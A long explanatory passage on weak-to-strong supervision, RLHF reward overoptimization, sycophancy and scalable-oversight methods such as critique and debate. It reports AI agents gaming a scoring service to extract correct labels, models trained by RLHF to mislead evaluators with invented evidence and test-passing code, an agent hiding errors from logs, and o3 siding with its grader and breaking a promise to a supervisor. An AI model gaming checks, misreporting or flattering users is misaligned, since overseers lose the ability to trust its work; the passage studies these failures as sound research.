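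Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet's preferences before training were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a one-word choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They also found that the agents tended to exploit features of their particular models and data.

### A score that depends on the right answers

The agents had no correct labels on their own machines, but a separate scoring service did, and they could submit predictions to it as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Some used this to cheat. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score would show which answer was correct. Agents also tried many random starting points, kept the model that scored highest by chance, and used it to train the next one.

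Others found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

Even when the agents used the service honestly, they also depended on the correct labels. Every score gave them some information about those labels, and over hundreds of hours they kept the ideas that scored well. So although the student was trained on a weak supervisor's labels, the agents chose the training method with help from the correct ones. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside for the final test.

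No such scoring service exists when people supervise a model on work they can't judge. A developer with a hundred candidate methods would have no score to distinguish a method that recovers 97% of the gap from one that does harm, as the agents' second-best method did on code. The mathematics and code results are better evidence than the 0.97 because the researchers chose the methods before trying them on those tasks, although they still adjusted some settings.

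The obvious way round this is to develop a method on tasks with known answers, then use it where the answers are unknown. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this for the reliability of labels. They trained a small network on one collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, whether each of the weak model's answers was correct. They then used the network to choose which labels to trust on other collections. In one test, the weak model was right 43.1% of the time and the student 73.8% before training. Training on a random selection of weak labels raised the student's accuracy to 74.7%, training on the trusted labels to 80.9%, and training on correct labels to 81.2%.

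With models from another family, the unfiltered labels did nearly as well as correct ones, so there was less to gain. The method also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. This limit is serious because tasks that nobody can check may differ from tasks with known answers in more ways than subject matter.

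*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes a similar point about using AI agents to research AI safety. If people train agents on easier tasks and rely on them for harder ones, they have to predict how well the training will carry over, because nobody can check the harder results directly. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports success on ten kinds of failure, but only ones that existing tests can measure.

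### Weak models are not people

Burns and colleagues concede two important differences between their experiment and people supervising a more capable model. One is that the student's task may have been easier because its pretraining data contained plenty of competent human work, including text much like some of the test questions. Knowledge that goes beyond what people have written might be harder to draw out. They partly addressed this concern with an experiment in which AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The students still did much better than AlexNet.

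The other difference is that a strong model may be much better at imitating people than at imitating a small language model. GPT-4's pretraining did little to teach it how a much smaller model goes wrong, so the small model's mistakes may have been hard for it to copy. But models pretrained on human writing learn a great deal about what people believe, like and overlook.

Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers and get 10 wrong because the worse answer sounds more confident. A model that has learned to identify the correct answer will match 90 of the labels, while one that has learned to predict which answer a rater would pick can match all 100. A model may have both concepts from pretraining, and plain training favours predicting the rater because that fits the labels better. A more capable model won't necessarily avoid this, since it may also be better at predicting raters.

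Burns and colleagues tried different kinds of artificial mistakes and found that students gained less when the mistakes were easy to imitate. The confidence loss could still help in those cases. It would be less useful if the student had already learned to predict the raters, because it would make the student more confident in those predictions. Testing whether the reward model agrees with raters on new pairs would not reveal the problem.

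## What happens to errors that the raters share?

If most raters are misled by a confident tone, adding more raters won't help. Majority voting corrects mistakes that raters make independently, but when most raters make the same mistake, a larger group is more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine questions in ten. The tenth has a wrong answer that sounds better than the correct one, and there they are right only 30% of the time. A single rater is then right on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of all questions. Panels that vote do better overall:

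| Raters voting | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 83% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% | just under 90% |
| A very large number | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The panel's overall accuracy levels off at about 90%, however many raters vote. As more raters are added, the panel does steadily worse on the misleading questions, until it gets them all wrong.

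A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would have the same fault, and training would magnify it. On a misleading question, 70% of the votes go to the wrong answer. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800. A policy that gave the right answer 99% of the time before training would give the wrong one 98% of the time afterward.

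### How optimization finds rare errors

Shared errors can do damage even when they are rare. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are wrong but convincing, and the reward model ranks these above all the others. A single output chosen at random will be bad 1% of the time. But developers often use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 100 answers, the chance of picking a bad one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500, it is over 99%. For the same reason, best-of-*n* sampling is useful when the rare, top-ranked outputs are better than anything the raters could write.

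An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. If a tester draws pairs of outputs at random, only about 2% of the pairs will contain one convincing error and one normal answer, so a reward model with no other faults would score about 98%.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because that takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. They could check a policy's "true" score at any point.

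The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. Two curves fitted the true score well, one for best-of-*n* sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, *a* reflects how fast the true score improves at first, and *b* reflects how much the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as *d* grows. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing from 100 answers gives a *d* of 1.9. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the true score would peak at 1.0 when the reward model chose from about 150 answers, and fall to 0.66 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

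Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Of the two policy sizes tested, the larger gained less from the training but didn't overoptimize more.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then go past the length at which longer stops being better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a more formal account. When a reward model has limited flexibility, its best fit to the starting model's answers differs from its best fit to the trained policy's answers, so even unlimited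 comparisons of the starting model's answers may lead to the wrong policy.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on raters' choices, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

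None of this measures shared human error. In the 2022 experiment, the large reward model's scores counted as correct by definition, so the curves show how far a reward model departs from its raters. Gao and colleagues point out that people also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that the experiment can't capture this. A reward model that matched its raters perfectly would still favour those answers.

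### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Measuring the second problem requires real people and an independent record of the right answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from a set called APPS, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

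The team trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable approximation of the students' checks, because the students typically wrote two or three simple tests.

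| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, but the models hardly got better at the tasks. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

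The trained question-answering model still invented evidence, but more persuasively. It supported one wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. After training, the programs were harder to read and passed the student evaluators' tests more often. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

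The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after RLHF, which means the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

The study is now old, used models of about 7 billion parameters, and gave evaluators little time for the material. Its programming result also depends on a reward that ignored most of the available tests. But Wen and colleagues rewarded approval, or an approximation of it, and never deception. The models still learned to exploit whatever the evaluators didn't check.

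### Flattery

Wen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were long, sounded assertive or agreed with the user. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy. It is harder to measure than length because agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

The best-known case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

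That feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the new signal weakened other reward models. Some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Users' approval had helped cause the problem, so it was a poor test for it. The testers' unease was better evidence, but nobody had specifically asked them to watch for flattery.

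A slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a lot of flattery, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Under light training, that probability changes by about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

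where the two averages are the rewards for answers that agree with the claim and answers that correct it. Agreement becomes more common if it earns more on average. The effect is largest when the model is undecided.

Small differences in reward grow quickly as training gets stronger. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the false claim 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 in reward. If the starting model agrees with the claim 20% of the time and β is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), and the policy agrees 65% of the time.

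Shapira and colleagues then tested whether public reward models favour flattery. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections did on the rest. Optimizing for reward through best-of-*n* sampling increased flattery on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second, as the theory predicts.

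How much raters prefer agreement is less clear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of human choices between answers. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In checks, its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. Each gap in the table is the share of preferred answers that agreed with the user more than the alternative did, minus the share that agreed less.

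| Collection | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, unsound moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and much of the preference for agreement was on claims where agreeing was right. But on unsound moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly preferred responses that validated the claim. Community Alignment's raters, recruited in five countries to capture differing values, slightly preferred responses that didn't.

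Shapira and colleagues had guessed that flattery would be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake in a flattering answer. Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both work that way. The comparison fits their guess but doesn't test it, because the collections also differ in prompts, models and instructions.

Raters aren't responsible for all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the end of pretraining to release. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models with only pretraining moved towards B, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They had presumably learned this from human writing.

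By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with later training dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained version did. For some of those models, the later training used only demonstrations, so learning from preferences can't be the sole cause.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, but the rater couldn't see whether it really was. More raters with the same view would have made the same mistake. Casper, Davies and colleagues briefly discussed such partial views in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and Lang, Foote and colleagues formalized the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

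In one model of RLHF, the rater sees a record of what the AI did, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The rater then scores the work by averaging the value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. RLHF teaches the AI to maximise how good its work looks to the rater. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log.

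Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0, and half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the rater values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
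| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide its errors. Honesty would earn more reward only if the rater were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues proved a general result for cases in which the same events always produce the same record. Write *J* for a policy's true average value and *J*<sub>obs</sub> for its value as the rater sees it. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

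$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

If the policy that RLHF prefers is not really the best one, and the best one does not have the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>, then the RLHF policy looks better than the best policy (higher *J*<sub>obs</sub>) but is worse (lower *J*). Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be larger. Either the rater overestimates the RLHF policy more (higher *E*⁺), which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less (lower *E*⁻).

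The second case is harmful because the policy does worse work to improve the rater's opinion of it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly hour with their supervisor going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next step. In their software example, a rater who distrusts short logs teaches the agent to produce long ones that nobody wants to read.

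The problem arises even though the rater in the proof has no other weaknesses. The rater has stable values and, apart from random slips, chooses whichever record looks better. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be, and it may be trivial if only trivial things are hidden from the rater.

### Siding with the grader

A model could learn to flatter without any idea that someone is grading it. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because aiming to please the grader and aiming to help the user produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work.

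The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by training a model on fictional documents. They wrote thousands of articles, memos and transcripts in which an automated code grader rewarded one programming style and users preferred another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers supplied this information through training because the model might recognise a test if the information appeared in a prompt.

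They applied this to four stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices among the other three changed comparatively little.

In a further test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a programming task that it couldn't finish without breaking its word. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it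 saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate.

The grader in this study was a program that scores code, not a person. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence for a rising trend comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results, so failing to find reward-seeking in another model would be weak evidence that it is absent. Still, the study weakens the hope that a strong model will use its better knowledge to correct its raters' mistakes, because a reward-seeking model would give raters the wrong answer they expect even if it knew they were wrong.

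### What reduces the damage

The oldest remedy is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the flattery example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would cut agreement with the false claim from 65% to 23%, but it would also weaken everything else the raters taught. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping the training early. At any distance from the starting model, the penalty did not improve the true score, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

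Shapira and colleagues proposed a narrower penalty, which reduces the reward only for agreeing with a false claim. They proved that the right penalty stops training from increasing flattery while changing the policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced flattery by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Both methods need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the narrower penalty also needs a way to identify false claims.

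Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and accept a high score only if they agree on it. Suppose three reward models each overrate a different, random 1% of outputs. All three will overrate only about one output in a million, and best-of-100 sampling will almost never return one. But if the errors come from the raters' choices, all three models learn the same errors, and the chance of returning an overrated output goes back to 63%. Real ensembles probably fall between these two cases, since Gao and colleagues mention that reward models correlate substantially with one another.

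Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final true score. With *a* at 1, *b* at 0.25 and *d* at 4, four rounds would raise that score from 2.6 to 4.0. They didn't test this prediction.

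New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model several times, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is likely to write. If both answers in a pair are now three times as probable as they were, the pair counts nine times as much. This produced better policies than standard RLHF on summaries and chatbot answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's new answers into good and bad, then update the reward model on those answers without new human labels. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%.

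These methods keep the reward model closer to its raters' judgement, or at least to its own earlier estimate of that judgement. If the raters prefer a convincing wrong answer, they will show the same preference in new comparisons, and sorting answers by the reward model's own scores will not reveal the mistake.

Only better information about the truth can correct a shared error. Lang and colleagues gave the learning program an exact account of what the rater believed on seeing each log, so it could allow for the information the rater lacked. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, this version found it in three of them, once by luck. In practice nobody has such an account, and even with one, several possible goals sometimes fit the rater's choices equally well.

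Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of on approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Giving raters more time may not be enough. The people who made the judgements used to train the specialised question-answering reward model had no time limit, yet evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the policy trained on it, up from 41% before that training.

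## Can raters be helped to judge work beyond their own ability?

Another model may be able to show raters what is wrong with a persuasive answer that misleads most of them. A model can also divide a long piece of work into parts small enough to check, or argue against a second model in front of the rater. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they hope the help will improve as the supervised models do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that the person judging the work is fast becoming the weak link, and that mistakes people make under time pressure are trained into the AI system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how well today's oversight would work as AI systems become more capable and how it could get worse.

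The help has to come from a model that people can't fully trust. If they could rely on it to report its own mistakes, they would have much less need to supervise it.

### Testing the help on questions that experts can answer

To find out whether help works, researchers need questions that the raters can't answer alone but somebody else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method except asking the experts or reading anything they have written. The experts mark the results at the end.

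Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model's training data contains more medical research than any doctor has read, but also debunked studies and ill-informed social media posts. People with no medical training, who could not consult a medical textbook, would have to get the model to give only sound advice. If non-experts regularly succeeded at such tasks on the first attempt, there would be some reason to trust their method on work that no expert can check.

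Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their non-experts could chat with a language model but not train it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, taken from MMLU. Another had only five minutes to answer each QuALITY question about a long story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
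|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed more than half of the gap between one unaided person and the experts. People with the model also did better than the model alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers but had learned when to doubt it. Some asked for individual facts before mentioning the question, or asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between. With the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

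The conditions were easier than they would be in real supervision. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tricks worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five people in each group, because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided and didn't need the model. The groups were also overconfident. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Some participants had believed false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible.

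### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Someone who can't say whether a treatment plan is safe may still be able to check one dose against a printed limit. Decomposition relies on this. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one form, factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, automates the process in rounds:

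1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines the answers.
3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now deal with harder parts.

In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for RLHF called recursive reward modelling. Raters train a model on work they can judge, and that model then helps them judge the work of a more capable model. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, the hope is for a series of better and better reward models, each helping to train more powerful systems.

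Both schemes assume that the parts are easier to judge than the whole and that the person can put the answers back together. Small mistakes also add up. If a plan needs 20 separate checks and a rater gets each one right 95% of the time, all 20 verdicts will be right only 36% of the time. With three raters voting on each check, the figure rises to 86% if their mistakes are independent.

Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will themselves require judgement. For example, someone deciding whether a new AI agent is secretly working against its developers has to judge how much weight to give an experiment on a different model. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but it is unknown how far that holds for AI safety research.

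In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give a deeper reason why some judgements can't be split into smaller ones. An expert's confidence may come from having seen many cases, rather than from a chain of steps that a layperson could follow. They think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of a conclusion far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

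Knowledge engineers had the same problem when they asked doctors for their rules. In the Dreyfus brothers' example, an experienced driver changes gear on hearing the engine race, and no set of smaller questions would let someone who can't hear the engine check that decision. RLHF avoided the problem by asking raters only for a choice. Decomposition brings it back, because someone has to put the reasons into words that a non-expert can check.

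### Having a model point out the flaws

A rater who overlooks a wrong date might well check it if a model flagged it. Critique methods rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. The rater reads a model's objections first, then still judges the whole answer.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did the same for model-written code. The critics also invented problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise.

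A critic's invented flaws can cancel its whole benefit if the rater believes them. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic objects to 16 of those 20 but also to 16 of the 80 sound programs. A rater who accepts every program is wrong about 20. A rater who believes every objection is also wrong about 20, because the critic missed four bugs and invented 16. A rater who checks each objection correctly is wrong only about the four programs whose bugs the critic missed.

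Elasky and colleagues measured how much this checking matters, using language models in every role. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, run on the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The tasks were programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

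The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had done its own checking, first without a critic and then with one.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
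| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also began to summarise the objections instead of testing them. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge kept checking. The judges' final scores were within three points of the critic's, so a judge could reach about the same level as its critic but didn't clearly exceed it.

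In those three pairs, the judge became 7 to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong answer and hardly more likely to reject a right one. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful correction for training, because a policy rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues also let the proposer and critic exchange rebuttals, but nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so for a single verdict, one independent objection helped almost as much as a full debate.

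### Why debate might work

A critique can be wrong, and a rater who can't judge the original answer may not be able to judge the critique either. The rater could ask for a critique of the critique, and so on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this into a method in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements, a person decides which one gave the more useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

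In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The full case for and against each destination would be very long, but the judge has to follow only the line of argument that the debaters picked because it decides the matter.

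Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues say whether it is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one subject to another.

They also used the mathematics of computation to show how much a limited judge could achieve. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on a question *q*, either yes or no. Ordinary RLHF can handle questions of the form

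$$\exists x\; H(q, x)$$

which means that there is some answer *x* that the judge can recognise as good, like the backflip. With an opponent, the form becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

so that *x* has to satisfy the judge whatever objection *y* the opponent raises. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, a judge with very limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

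For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 180 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob disputes it, so she has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She says 97 in the lower half, which is correct, and 83 in the upper half, where there are 75. Bob picks the upper half, and she has to divide it again. After ten divisions, one number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether each pair of figures adds up to her figure for the range she divided. For a billion numbers, 30 divisions would be enough.

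*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and proves that this number can be very small. But these results assume ideal debaters and judges that make no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present their own results as an analogy, to show that the judge's limits need not cap what training can teach.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. The task suited debate because the agents could not lie about a pixel, as they could if they were arguing in sentences.

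### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half Alice has miscounted. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that an honest debater often can't locate the error like this. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know must contain a mistake, although neither knows where.

Their simplest example is a very large number. Both debaters know from a reliable test that it is not prime, but neither knows its factors. Alice dishonestly argues that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and claims that the large number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor. If he has to guess, she can split the claim he chose in the same way. After ten splits, his chance of having guessed right every time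 may be only about one in a thousand.

A judge might see through this trick, since Bob can explain why his test is trustworthy. But Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these were much harder to tell from honest ones. A sound argument can also have dozens of steps, and a dishonest opponent can always reply that one of them is probably wrong. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which is hard for a layperson.

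They had blocked some other tricks. For example, a debater might use a vague phrase and later claim whatever meaning was convenient, so the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since. They had no such remedy for the hidden flaw, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is short enough to search for mistakes, or when its conclusion would still hold despite a few.

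Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to find the mistake. Alice must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

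In the example of the large number, Bob could say that each of Alice's two claims has a 50% chance of being true. Both have to be true for the number to be prime, so by his figures the chance that it is prime is at most 50%. To win, Alice would have to show that one of his figures is wrong, and she doesn't know where the factors are either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably beat, without much more computing power than she has.

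However, Bob can also defeat some honest arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and Bob gives each one a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, even if every step is true. The protocol therefore accepts only what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. To show that a computer program works, Alice might offer many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them matter little. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it.

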